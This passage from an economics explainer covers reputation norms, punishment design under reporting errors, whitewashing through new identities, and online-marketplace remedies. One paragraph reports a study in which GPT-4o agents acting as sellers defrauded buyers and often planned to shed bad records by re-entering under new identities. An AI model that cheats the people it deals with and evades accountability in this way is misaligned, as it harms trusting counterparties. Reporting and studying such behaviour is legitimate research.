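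A long punishment doesn't need a long scale of labels. As Dal Bó points out, a community can manage with two labels, guilty and innocent, if it forgives each compliant guilty player with probability p every period. For penance in the donation game, the threshold then becomes

δ ≥ c/[c + p(b − c)].

With p = 1/2, a penance lasts two periods on average. If b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is then 0.50, compared with 0.58 for a fixed penance of two periods. With p = 1/3, it is 0.60, compared with 0.69 for a fixed penance of three periods. Random forgiveness requires less patience because each act of help might restore the player's reputation at once, whereas under a fixed penance the player must help for the full term first.

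Dal Bó found a real example of a two-label system in a surfing magazine. At one surf camp, anyone who dropped in on too many of the others' waves had to wear a bright pink jersey the next day, and the others could then drop in on that person's waves. They only had to see the jersey to follow the rule, so they did not need to know what had happened the day before. Since the other surfers could retaliate but did not have to, the camp's rule resembled simple standing more than a reset.

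### Losing good standing for ever

Exclusion is most severe when it is permanent, which is the limit as L goes to infinity. A player who refuses once is then excluded forever, and the threshold is c/b. If nobody makes mistakes, this severity does no harm, because nobody is ever punished. Penance cannot be permanent, because a player who can never return to the top has no reason to help anybody.

Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, use permanent exclusion in a market where buyers learn about sellers from one another. A seller earns 1 by supplying high quality and 1 + g by supplying low quality to a buyer who expects high quality. Under their "unforgiving" strategies, a buyer who learns that a seller has cheated never buys from her again, and a seller who has cheated supplies low quality from then on. Buyers have no reason to return to a seller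 who has cheated, because they would only get low quality. If all buyers knew about every past sale, sellers would stay honest whenever δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Ahn and Suominen made the boycott permanent partly because buyers could not agree on when a temporary one should end. Buyers hear about a seller's misconduct at different times and often don't know when it first happened.

Permanent punishment is more dangerous when it falls on everyone. Kandori showed that a community can sustain cooperation without any labels, even if players know only what has happened to them. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everybody, and defection spreads until nobody cooperates. The prospect of this collapse deters the first defection. But as Ahn and Suominen note, one "insane" player who never cooperates is enough to destroy cooperation for the whole population. Under Dal Bó's norms, including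 those that punish everyone, play returns to normal within T periods after any finite number of deviations.

### Kings and serfs

The reset rule does not require the action rule to be fair. Observers check only whether each person does what the norm prescribes for them, and the norm can prescribe different actions for different people.

Dal Bó illustrates this with a society of four people who meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 0, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets −3. One player, the king, always defects, and the other three, the serfs, always cooperate, even with the king. If anyone deviates, everybody defects forever. The king earns 4 per period. A serf meets the king a third of the time and another serf two thirds, so she earns an average of (−3 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1/3 per period.

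A serf who meets the king can save 3 by defecting, but she then loses an average of 1/3 in every later period. She obeys if

3 ≤ δ(1/3)/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.9.

When a serf meets another serf, defecting would gain her only 2, so a δ of 6/7, or about 0.86, is enough to deter her. The king never wants to deviate, and once everybody defects, nobody can do better by cooperating. The norm is therefore a perfect equilibrium for any δ of at least 0.9.

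The serfs put up with the king because they would otherwise lose the benefits of cooperating with one another. A king with only one serf could not get as much, because the serf would obey only if the king cooperated more than 60% of the time, which would limit the king to less than 2.8 per period. Community enforcement therefore allows more exploitation than two people could sustain on their own.

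The same example shows why punishers sometimes need a reward. Suppose one serf has deviated and the others punish her by defecting only when they meet her. An obedient serf now gets 0 from the deviator, 2 from the other obedient serf and −3 from the king, an average of −1/3. She could avoid this loss by deviating as well, since a punished serf gets 0. If the deviator instead has to cooperate while others defect against her, the obedient serf gets 4 from that meeting and averages 1, three times what she normally earns.

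This kind of inequality can also arise in the donation game with two reputation levels. Suppose a quarter of the members are nobles who never help anyone, and commoners must help every noble and any other commoner with a good reputation. A commoner who refuses to help a noble loses her good reputation. With b = 3 and c = 1, a good reputation is worth 2.25 per period to a commoner, because only other commoners help her, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.33 to 0.44. Nobles also get help only from commoners, so they earn 2.25 per period, while commoners earn 1.25 because they also give help.

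Dal Bó also constructs a ten-person society with three castes, in which a lone cooperator now gets −1 instead of −3. The one person at the top always defects and earns 4 per period. The three in the middle cooperate with their equals and superiors and earn 3 each. The six at the bottom cooperate with everybody and earn 2/3 each. Universal cooperation would give each person 2, for a total of 20 rather than 17, but patient players can sustain either arrangement. Dal Bó compares such norms with the economist George Akerlof's account of caste in India, where people who failed to treat outcastes as the code required became outcastes themselves.

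For the castes in this example to persist, it is enough that everyone expects the others to enforce the ranking. The castes need not differ in talent, wealth or taste, whereas many theories of discrimination start from such differences. The folk theorem therefore shows only that a very wide range of arrangements, good and bad, can enforce themselves. It doesn't predict that communities with reputations will be cooperative or fair.

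### When nobody judges the punishers

In the donation game, refusing to help a bad recipient saves the donor the cost c, so simple standing works without penalizing donors who fail to punish. In other settings, punishing means giving up a profitable deal, and people may not do it unless they are penalized for failing to punish.

For example, *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018) models credit markets in a large society where each lender meets each borrower only once. A loan that the borrower repays is worth 1 to each side. If the borrower defaults, he gets 1 + g and the lender loses ℓ. Occasionally a borrower is unable to repay. The natural punishment is to stop lending to defaulters for a while, but each lender cares only about his current loan, and nobody will treat him differently later for having lent to a defaulter.

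The model also assumes that records expire, as credit records do in most countries. In the United States, credit bureaus must remove a Chapter 7 bankruptcy from a person's record after ten years. One study of 113 countries with credit bureaus found that about 90% limit how long bureaus may report such information.

Suppose records cover three periods, δ is 0.9, g is 2, and involuntary defaults are too rare to affect the calculation. If lenders refuse everybody with a default on record, a borrower with a clean record who defaults gains 2 today and loses three loans, worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44, so he repays. Now suppose Ben defaulted three periods ago and asks Ann for a loan. His default will disappear from his record by the next period, so he has exactly as much to lose as a borrower with a clean record, and he will repay. Ann can see when he defaulted and gains 1 by lending to him.

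Every other lender will reason the same way, so defaulters miss only two loans, worth 1.71. This is less than the 2 they gain, so borrowers with clean records will default too, and nobody will lend to anyone. Longer records don't prevent this. If records cover ten periods, lenders will first readmit borrowers after nine periods, then after eight, and so on until the punishment is too short to deter anyone. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that lending collapses this way whenever lenders see the complete record of any fixed number of recent periods. The result applies to equilibria that survive small random changes in payoffs, which rules out the kind of indifference that Takahashi's equilibrium relies on.

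Bhaskar and Thomas find that, when records expire, a community can't deter lenders from dealing with excluded borrowers by judging the lenders too, as a reset norm does, and making them suffer for it later. If records lasted for ever, the community could instead make excluded borrowers unattractive to lenders by ending each borrower's exclusion on a fixed date, whatever he does in the meantime. He would then default on any loan he received before that date, so no lender would offer him one. A reset, by contrast, punishes a second default with a new term of exclusion, which gives a borrower near the end of his term a good reason to repay and so makes him attractive to lenders.

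Bhaskar and Thomas also found that giving lenders less information solves the problem when records expire. Suppose Ann learns only whether a borrower has defaulted at any time in the last three periods. By defaulting again, someone who defaulted one period ago would lose one more loan, worth 0.73, and someone who defaulted two periods ago would lose two, worth 1.54. Both losses are smaller than the 2 gained by defaulting, so both would default. Only borrowers in their last period of exclusion would repay. If the three groups are equally large and a default costs Ann 1, lending to a borrower with a bad record loses her 1/3 on average. Because she can't tell which of them would repay, it is in her own interest to keep up the punishment by refusing them all.

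If a default costs the lender less than half of what a repaid loan earns, Ann would lend even to this mixed group. The community then needs to exclude defaulters for longer than it takes to deter borrowers, so that a larger share of those with bad records would default again. Alternatively, lenders can sometimes lend to people with bad records. Those who default again start a new term of exclusion, which raises the share of risky borrowers until lending to the group is no longer profitable. This second approach keeps the punishment as mild as possible for borrowers, but it can leave so many of them with bad records that lenders earn little.

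## How severe punishment should be when mistakes happen

If nobody makes mistakes, the threat of a reset is never carried out, so the community loses nothing however harsh the reset is. When mistakes happen, innocent people lose their reputations, and the community loses b − c each time a donor refuses to help one of them. A harsher punishment can give people a stronger reason to help, but it also leads to more of these refusals.

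Zhang and colleagues treat this as a design problem in which a community chooses the number of levels and the action rule that give its members the highest average payoff, provided nobody gains by deviating. As before, δ = β(1 − α), where β is patience and α is the share of members replaced each period by newcomers, who start at the top level. After each act, the recipient reports what the donor did, and the report is wrong with probability ε. Because a donor can only help or refuse, a wrong report under a reset norm always makes compliance look like deviation or deviation look like compliance.

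### How many people are being punished

Suppose that everyone follows the norm. In each period a fraction ε of donors look like deviators and drop to level 0, and a fraction 1 − α of these stay in the community. The share of members at level 0 is therefore (1 − α)ε. To reach level θ, a member must then stay for θ more periods without another wrong report, so for every level below the top

share at level θ = (1 − α)^(θ+1) (1 − ε)^θ ε,

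and everyone else is at the top. The community reaches these shares within L + 1 periods, whatever shares it starts from. They don't depend on the action rule, because a wrong report is equally likely whether the donor was supposed to help or to refuse.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, β is 0.8, α is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and b is 10, so δ is 0.72. One report in five is wrong, a high error rate that makes the harm from punishment easy to see. At any time, 18% of members are at level 0, even though every member follows the norm.

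Wrong reports also weaken incentives. As with the assessment errors considered earlier, following the norm improves a donor's chances by only 1 − 2ε, so she is willing to help if

δ(1 − 2ε)[V(next level up) − V(0)] ≥ c.

Under stern judging, the difference in brackets is b, so the condition becomes c/b ≤ β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε). In the example, donors help if c is at most 4.32.

The same condition shows the effect of longer punishments. The table compares penance, where donors help only recipients at the top, with exclusion, where members below the top neither give nor receive help. "Help" is the percentage of meetings in which the donor helps, which equals members' average payoff as a percentage of the maximum, b − c.

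| Punishment length L | Penance: help | Penance: highest c | Exclusion: help | Exclusion: highest c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 4.32 | 67% | 2.62 |
| 2 | 69% | 2.49 | 48% | 3.20 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.43 | 36% | 3.30 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.03 | 15% | 2.79 |

A longer exclusion always made it easier to keep people at the top helping when there were no mistakes. When mistakes happen, a longer exclusion also leaves fewer people at the top to reward a good reputation, so that reputation is worth less. In this example, exclusions of more than three periods therefore weaken the incentive to help. If donors refuse only recipients at level 0, they help in 82% of meetings and c can be as high as 4.32, whatever the number of levels. This rule does at least as well as penance and exclusion on both measures.

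### The best rule with two levels

Zhang and colleagues completely solve the case of two reputation levels, good and bad. They show that only four of the 16 action rules can be best, and one of these is never to help anybody. Under the other three, everyone helps good recipients, so they differ only in who refuses to help bad ones.

| Who refuses bad recipients | Help | Value of a good reputation | Highest c |
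|---|---|---|---|
| Only bad donors | 96.8% | 0.18(b − c) | 0.72 |
| Only good donors (consistent standing) | 85.2% | 0.82b + 0.18c | 3.84 |
| All donors (stern judging) | 82.0% | b | 4.32 |

The best choice is the mildest rule that still gives donors enough reason to help. When c is at most 0.72, good donors can help everybody, and donors refuse only when two bad players meet, which happens 3.2% of the time. Between 0.72 and 3.84, consistent standing is best. Between 3.84 and 4.32, only stern judging works, and above 4.32 cooperation ends.

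A community with two reputation levels has few rules to choose from, so a small change in c can greatly affect the average payoff. If c rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the average payoff falls from 9.0 to 7.9 per period, because good donors have to start refusing to help bad recipients.

The mildest rule depends on mistakes, because only bad donors punish, and nearly all of them are innocent people whose acts somebody misreported. If 1% of reports are wrong instead of 20%, there are so few bad donors that the rule works only when c is below about 0.06.

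Turnover makes members care less about the future, but it also replaces members whose reputations are damaged with newcomers who start at the top reputation. If α rises from 0.1 to 0.5, help under consistent standing rises from 85% to 91%, while the highest c at which the norm works falls from 3.84 to 2.21.

Zhang and colleagues consider only norms that punish every departure from the action rule. Simple standing does not, and it would do better than stern judging here. If Ann refuses a bad recipient and he reports that she helped, she stays good, so a wrong report can harm her only when she meets a good recipient. Donors help in 84.7% of meetings under simple standing, compared with 82.0% under stern judging, and the highest c is still 4.32. Sugden's standing likewise does better than consistent standing, with help in 86.8% of meetings and a highest c of about 4.0. Punishing people for helping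 bad recipients therefore reduces helping when reports are unreliable, because people can lose their reputation by mistake in more meetings.

### Why more levels never hurt

Adding a reputation level cannot lower the best attainable welfare, because a community can always ignore the extra level. *Designing Social Norm Based Incentive Schemes to Sustain Cooperation* (Zhang, Park and van der Schaar, 2012) proves this by adding a level L + 1 above the old top level, L, and having people at L + 1 act and receive help exactly as people at L do. The two levels together contain as many people as L did before, and payoffs and incentives are unchanged.

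Adding a third reputation level can raise the rate of cooperation, because the community can also use the new level to make finer distinctions. With three levels in the running example, 18% of members are at level 0, 13% at level 1 and 69% at level 2. If the cost c is below about 0.54, the best rule is that only donors at level 1 refuse recipients at level 0. These meetings are rare, so donors help 97.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% under the best rule with two levels. As c rises, more donors have to refuse recipients at level 0, until all of them do. Zhang and colleagues find that at every cost in between, donors should keep helping recipients at levels 1 and 2.

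Extra levels are harmless because a community doesn't have to punish people at the new levels, so this result doesn't favour longer punishments. The table above shows what happens when a community does punish people at those levels. In numerical examples with c = 1, extra levels also helped by allowing some cooperation to survive at higher rates of error and turnover.

### Dropping a few levels instead of all of them

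In credit ratings and car insurance, one bad event usually lowers a rating without resetting it. A driver who has one accident moves down a few classes and keeps the rest of her no-claims record. Zhang and colleagues model this by having a player who appears to deviate drop M levels, or to level 0 if she has fewer than M. A full reset is the case M = L.

Take four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and let donors refuse only recipients at level 0. With the example's values this gives:

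| Levels lost, M | Members at level 0 | Help | Highest c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 93.9% | 1.03 |
| 3 (full reset) | 18.0% | 82.0% | 4.32 |

When M is 2, a player at the top who refuses to help drops to level 1, where everybody still helps her. The drop is a warning, and she misses help only if another bad report follows within the next two periods. Someone who complies is unlikely to get a second bad report that soon, so few innocent people lose help. But a player who refuses once also risks little, so the warning deters people only while c is low. At c = 1 it is enough, and donors help in 94% of meetings instead of the 85% that two levels with a full reset would allow.

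The best M therefore rises with c. Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern with four levels when they choose the best action rule for each M. As helping becomes more costly, the best M rises from a drop of one level to two and then three, until cooperation is no longer possible.

A larger drop can strengthen incentives for players at the top but weaken them for players at the bottom. Suppose donors help only recipients at their own level or above, and c is 1. For a player at the top, a drop of one level reduces her total future payoff by 9.2, and a drop to the bottom reduces it by 14.7. But a player already at level 0 gains 4.8 by moving up when M is 1 and only 4.1 when M is 3, because a larger drop makes it harder for her to keep what she gains.

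### Resetting only some of the time

Zhang and colleagues also suggest resetting an apparent deviator with probability q and otherwise leaving her reputation alone. They don't work this out, but for stern judging the calculation is short. A good player who refuses someone she should help now loses her reputation less often, so her incentive shrinks roughly in proportion to q. It shrinks a little less than that, since a good reputation that can survive a wrong report is worth slightly more than b. She is willing to help if

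qδ(1 − 2ε)b ≥ c[1 − δε(1 − q)].

The community does best to choose the smallest q that satisfies this condition.

| c | Smallest q | Help with random resets | Help under the best two-level reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 87.3% | 85.2% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 83.3% | 82.0% |

At c = 1, guaranteed punishment deters people far more than necessary, and ignoring four out of five bad reports avoids most of the waste. The benefit of ignoring reports nearly disappears as c approaches 4.32, where the community needs the full punishment. Random resets require someone to draw lots honestly, and members must trust that the draw is fair.

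A community can also make recovery random. Suppose a bad player who helps a good recipient becomes good again with probability r. The conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues derive for very rare mistakes and no discounting then imply that the community can forgive an unjustified refusal with any probability below 1 − rc/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, this limit is 2/3 if recovery is certain and 5/6 if it succeeds half the time. A bad reputation lasts longer when recovery is slow, so a smaller risk of getting one is enough to deter unjustified refusals.

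At the limit, halving r halves the number of people the community has to punish but doubles the time each stays bad, so the same amount of help is wasted. If players discount the future, missed help that comes late deters them less, so frequent short punishments waste less help than rare long ones.

### When nobody knows whose fault it was

In the models so far, a wrong report concerns one donor. Kawakami studies a harder case, in which two people work together and see only whether their joint project succeeds. It succeeds with probability 2/3 if both make an effort and 1/3 if only one does, and it always fails if neither does. On average, making an effort lowers a person's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2, so the expected payoffs are those of the two-way donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

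Under Kawakami's basic norm, players work with a good partner and shirk with a bad one. If two good players' project fails, both become bad, because nobody can tell which of them shirked, if either did. When a good player meets a bad one, only the bad player works. The good player stays good whatever happens, and the bad player becomes good if the project succeeds. Two bad players both shirk and stay bad. In the long run, half the players are good and the average payoff is 1/2, compared with 1 if everyone always worked. The norm is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.75.

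Forgiveness raises the average payoff but requires more patient players. If each of two bad players who meet becomes good with probability 1/4, the share of good players and the average payoff both rise to 0.60. If instead each of two good players who fail keeps their reputation with probability 1/4, both figures rise to 0.57. Either change raises the required δ from 0.75 to 0.86, because a player who shirks may also be forgiven. Forgiving bad pairs therefore raises the payoff more than forgiving failed good pairs, at the same required δ. Kawakami searched by computer for better versions with the same action rule and found that the average payoff can approach but not reach 2/3.

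Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed that two people who always work with each other cannot average a payoff above 1/2 in any equilibrium. Strangers following the basic norm do as well as any such pair, and with forgiveness they do better. The norm wastes less because a bad player who meets a good one has to work for her, so she gains part of what he loses.

### Small communities and chance

In a very large population, wrong reports average out and the share of bad players stays constant. In a small one, a chance run of wrong reports can ruin many reputations at once, and the remaining members may see no point in helping. Zhang and van der Schaar (2011) study this possibility in *Strategic Learning and Robust Protocol Design for Online Communities with Selfish Users*. In their model, members at level h or above count as good. Good members help only each other, while bad members must help everybody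 until they return to h, and any apparent deviation resets a member to 0.

Occasionally, members reconsider and choose whatever is best for them given the current mix of reputations. They expect people at level 0 to help nobody and everyone else to follow the norm. Zhang and van der Schaar study the states in which the community spends its time in the very long run if mistakes are extremely rare, which they call stochastically stable. They prove that in all of these states, each member either is at the top level and complies, or is at level 0 and never helps.

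Suppose that a share p of the others are at the top. A member at the top can look forward to p(b − c) in each later period, so she is willing to pay c now if

δp(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 1/2, this requires p to be at least 1/2. If mistakes push more than half of the members to the bottom before they can recover, the others stop helping and cooperation collapses. It can resume only if a run of mistakes happens to return enough members to the top.

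When h is 1, people at the bottom start to help again at the same p at which people at the top would stop. What matters is whether this p is above or below one half. If it is below, destroying cooperation takes more mistakes than restoring it, and the community spends almost all its time cooperating. This requires

δ > 2c/(b + c).

For larger h, recovery is harder for two reasons. A person at the bottom must help for h periods before anyone rewards her, so she needs to see more people at the top before she will try. And someone who never helps needs h lucky mistakes in a row to become good. The condition becomes

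bδ^h − cδ^(h−1) > hc(1 − δ^h).

The table gives the lowest δ for b = 3 and c = 1. The middle column gives the requirement when everyone else is already at the top and stays there. This requirement is the same as for penance of length h.

| h | If everyone else cooperates | For cooperation to prevail in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Long punishments are risky in a small community, even if they deter members with good reputations from defecting, because each member with a bad reputation who stops cooperating makes a good reputation less valuable to the others.

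Zhang and van der Schaar also simulated a community of 1,000 with four levels, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 1/2. When 5% of reports were wrong, about 90% of members were at the top level after 60 million periods and nearly all the others were at the bottom. When 20% were wrong, the shares at each level kept fluctuating. In another version, members learned from their own experience how others behaved. The community reached the same state after about 70 million periods with 500 members and 90 million with 1,000.

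No real community lasts that long, so the long-run result has little relevance to large ones. With these values, about 500 people in a community of 1,000 would have to lose their reputations at almost the same time for cooperation to collapse, compared with about five in a group of ten. Small groups are also safer when their members are patient. At δ = 0.9, members at the top keep helping as long as 6% of the others are also at the top, so one other cooperator is enough in a group of ten.

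## Escaping punishment by taking a new identity

A reputation reset punishes a player only if she can't get rid of her record. In a village she would have to move away to escape it, but on a website she can open a new account and return as a newcomer, which researchers call whitewashing. Whether she benefits depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity and on how the community treats newcomers.

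### Where newcomers should start

If newcomers start as good under simple standing or stern judging, Ben, who has a bad reputation, will pay up to b for a new identity, because a good reputation is worth b to him. With b = 3, he will keep his old identity and accept his punishment only if a new one costs at least 3.

Cooperation can survive with cheaper identities, though. Let w be the cost of a new identity, which a player pays at the start of the next period. If w is less than b, refusing a good recipient costs Ann only w, because she will buy a new identity rather than miss out on help. She still helps if δw ≥ c. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, this requires w to be at least 1.11. Between 1.11 and 3, people keep helping, and anyone who ends up with a bad reputation, even by mistake, pays w to replace it, much like a fine. Below 1.11, Ann and everybody else do better to refuse every time and return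 under a new name.

Starting newcomers as bad removes the temptation to take a new identity, even if members can change identities freely, because Ben would still have a bad reputation. But each honest newcomer then misses one act of help. If a tenth of members leave each period and nobody makes mistakes, donors help in 90% of meetings instead of all of them. If one report in five is also wrong, starting newcomers as bad reduces help under stern judging from 82% to 72% of meetings.

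With more than two levels, newcomers can start somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues let members see their new reputation at the end of each period and then decide whether to leave and rejoin at the starting level, K. Nobody wants to do this if

V(K) − V(θ) ≤ w for every level θ.

By the one-shot deviation test, a player who can't gain from a single refusal or a single change of identity can't gain from combining them either. Zhang and colleagues also show that no one gains by whitewashing under any reset norm if w is at least (b + c)/[1 − δ(1 − ε)], where ε is the rate of wrong reports. With the values from their main example and c = 1, this threshold is about 26, compared with 10 under stern judging.

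The table shows the choice under a three-period penance, with b = 3, δ = 0.9, a tenth of members leaving each period and no mistakes. A newcomer's loss is how much lower her expected total payoff is than that of someone who starts with the top reputation.

| Starting level K | Newcomer's loss | Lowest w that prevents whitewashing | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.13 | 0 | 73% |
| 1 | 5.70 | 2.43 | 81% |
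| 2 | 3.00 | 5.13 | 90% |
| 3 | 0 | 8.13 | 100% |

The newcomer's loss and the lowest w add up to 8.13, the difference in value between the top and bottom levels. If the community reduces the newcomer's loss, a deviator can gain the same amount by posing as a newcomer. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011), which deals with networks whose members share files directly, recommends the highest starting level at which whitewashing is still unprofitable. If a new identity costs 3, newcomers should start at level 1.

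Zhang and colleagues computed the best starting level for a norm with four levels and a full reset. If the action rule stays the same, a higher starting level increases both help and the temptation to whitewash. With the best action rule for each starting level, starting at the top gave the most help but prevented whitewashing only when c was small. At higher values of c, the best starting level dropped straight to 0, possibly because a deviator gains as much by returning at level 1 as at level 3 if donors refuse only recipients at level 0.

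When players must give up more payoff to take a new identity, the best starting reputation for newcomers rises or stays the same. When c, the payoff a donor gives up to help, increases, the best starting reputation falls or stays the same, because donors need a larger reward for a good reputation, and that larger reward also makes a fresh start more attractive.

### The limit on cooperation when identities are free

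Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation any norm could sustain if players could change identities freely. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and play the two-way donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. As before, newcomers replace a share α of the players after each period. Players can take a new identity before each meeting, and nobody can tell a player who has done so from a real newcomer. Everyone sees the full history of every identity. Players discount the future only because they might leave, so δ = 1 − α.

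If players can't change identities, stern judging sustains universal help as long as α is at most 1/2, which is the familiar condition δ ≥ c/b. It fails if new identities are free and newcomers start as good. Grim trigger played by the whole community still works if nobody makes mistakes, because a new identity is no use once everybody refuses to help.

A single mistake ends cooperation under this strategy. A more forgiving version, with punishments that last a few periods, fails in large communities because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period. For the same reason, newcomers would hardly ever benefit if the community refused them only after a period in which somebody deviated. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about four periods in 100,000 are free of mistakes.

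Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where mistakes are rare but do happen, the average payoff cannot be noticeably higher than

1 − α/(2 − α),

where 1 is the payoff from universal help. They prove this for α below 0.3, and the argument has three steps:

1. One player's deviation hardly affects how a large community treats the next period's newcomers. Someone who defects and comes back under a new name can therefore expect what any newcomer gets.
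2. Defecting gains a player 1 now. Since she stays for another period with probability 1 − α, being an established player must be worth at least 1/(1 − α) more than being a newcomer.
3. The cheapest way to create this difference is for established players to refuse newcomers who help them. Each such refusal costs the newcomer 2 and saves the established player 1, so it reduces total payoffs by only 1. Refusals between established players would make their position less valuable.

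A strategy in which newcomers "pay their dues" comes close to this limit. Two newcomers help each other, and so do two established players. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer helps and the other refuses with probability q, which depends on a public random draw. Anyone who breaks these rules has to take a new identity and pay dues again. An established player then earns 1 + αq per period, and a newcomer earns 1 − 2(1 − α)q in her first. Dues are just high enough to deter defection when

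(1 − α)(2 − α)q = 1.

With α = 0.1, q is 0.58. Newcomers earn −0.05 in their first period and established players earn 1.06. Players refuse to help 5.3% of the time, compared with 10% if everybody always refused newcomers.

Greater patience does not remove this loss. The players in the model already care about the next period as much as the present one, provided they are still there. However patient they are, the dues must outweigh the gain from one defection, and they fall on honest newcomers too because nobody can tell honest newcomers from defectors. Wolitzky notes that the limit applies for any discount factor.

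The loss matters less when players stay longer. Each player loses 1/(2 − α) over a lifetime, or about half the value of one period of mutual help. That loss is 0.5% of the lifetime total if players stay for 100 periods on average, and 11% if they stay for five.

The result also limits how much a community can gain by changing its treatment of newcomers in response to recent events. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) proposes lowering the starting reputation when whitewashing is common and raising it when it is rare. The scheme counts members who leave with a reputation at or above the average starting value as honest departures, because they would gain nothing by starting again. Adjusting the starting reputation could help a community that doesn't know how easily its members can get new identities. But if identities are free and mistakes occur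 at a steady rate, this can't work noticeably better than constant dues.

### Erasing part of a record

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players must either keep their whole record or discard all of it. Some sellers can do better by paying dissatisfied customers to delete their reviews. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies players who can erase individual entries and finds that cooperation becomes almost impossible when these players live very long.

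A player can always keep her record as it is by erasing the latest entry, so her prospects never get worse. She will help only if a longer record improves her prospects enough, and such an improvement can happen only a limited number of times. Once her prospects can't get any better, she stops helping. If lives are very long, either most players have reached this point or those who haven't rarely help.

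At intermediate lifespans, some cooperation can persist if helping costs less when the partner defects. Players who have never helped then help those who have, so that they too count as having helped, and never help again. In the two-way donation game, where helping always costs c, Pei finds no cooperation at any lifespan in equilibria that remain under small random changes in payoffs.

Even a few players who erase their records can do a lot of harm. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, considers a firm that is probably honest but might be an opportunist that can cheaply delete evidence of poor quality. Customers see the remaining record but not how much is missing. If firms last a long time, customers expect honest firms to have long records, so they distrust any firm with a short record. An opportunistic firm can still build a reputation, but this takes so long that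 it gains almost nothing overall.

### Fees, deposits and irreplaceable identities

An entry fee can replace dues. In Friedman and Resnick's game with α = 0.1, a fee of c/δ = 1.11, the same value as before, is enough to deter defection. Since a fee only moves money between people, newcomers can receive help from the start.

Fees are hard to set because people differ in wealth and in how long they expect to stay. If the community shares out the fees among its members, some will stay just to collect them, while people who expect to leave soon won't get their money back. If the operator keeps the fees, the charge may exclude poorer people. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. A fee would have to be at least 111 to deter the rich, but a poor player can expect to gain no more than 10 from an average stay.

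Unlike a fee, a deposit is refundable to honest members, but somebody must decide when a player forfeits it. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested deposits in a simulated market where the language model GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. A seller earned 4 from an honest sale of a high-quality item and 6 from passing off a low-quality one. When only ratings restrained the sellers, 63% of their answers about their plans showed an intention to shed a bad record by re-entering the market.

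In another version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. The average number of fraudulent sales per simulation fell from 46 to 14. A new identity doesn't protect a seller from losing the deposit, because the penalty applies to the sale itself. Lei and colleagues did not measure how much of the fall came from sellers re-entering less often under new identities.

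Friedman and Resnick prefer identities that people cannot replace. An intermediary gives each person at most one pseudonym for a particular community, and members refuse to help anyone without one. Stern judging then works again, and players earn on average at least 98% of the maximum payoff if they make mistakes 1% of the time.

A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets members remain anonymous. Friedman and Resnick compare it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. Ann puts her chosen pseudonym inside and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside. She can then prove that her pseudonym is valid without the intermediary knowing what it is.

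The system needs a reliable way to check who people are, and someone could still obtain extra pseudonyms by using other people's names. Ford and Strauss (2008) propose "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person so that each gets only one pseudonym. Designers also have to choose how many activities one pseudonym should cover. If it covers many, misconduct in one activity has consequences in the others, but people find it harder to keep different parts of their lives separate.

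### Newcomers on eBay

eBay shows how a marketplace can combine these remedies. Members who change their user name keep their feedback, but Friedman and Resnick pointed out that anyone could register again with a new email address and leave no trace of the old account.

Buyers offer new sellers less than established ones. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established dealer sell matching lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, a difference of 8.1% of the selling price. One or two negative ratings did not change how much they would pay a new seller. A new seller with one or two bad ratings therefore had little reason to start again under another name, while an established seller would lose a good reputation by doing so.

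eBay now imposes dues of its own. Under payment terms that changed in December 2024, it may hold a new seller's money until the buyer's item arrives, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay's Mixed Messaging On Payout Holds & Delays*. It also limits how many items new sellers can list each month and their total value. Closo's *eBay Seller Limits After 90 Days* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software to resellers, reports that these limits usually loosen after 90 days of clean selling.

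Holding the money makes it harder for a seller to take payment and disappear, and the limits reduce how much anyone can steal with a new account. But the limits also prevent honest sales. By Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, lower prices are a less wasteful form of dues, because the buyer gains what the new seller loses.

US law has made it harder for larger sellers to change identity. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to collect, verify and disclose information about high-volume sellers of new goods. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, lists a penalty of $50,120 per violation for marketplaces. The law covers sellers with at least 200 sales a year worth more than $5,000 in total, according to EEDesignIt's *The INFORM Act*. Someone who cheats on a small scale can therefore stay below the threshold.

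Marketplaces including eBay, Amazon and Etsy have suspended or removed nearly 3 million seller accounts since the law took effect, according to figures from Senator Dick Durbin in FOX 32 Chicago's *Nearly 3 million online seller accounts removed under federal law*. The total doesn't measure how many of those sellers came back under another name.

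## When observers disagree about who is good

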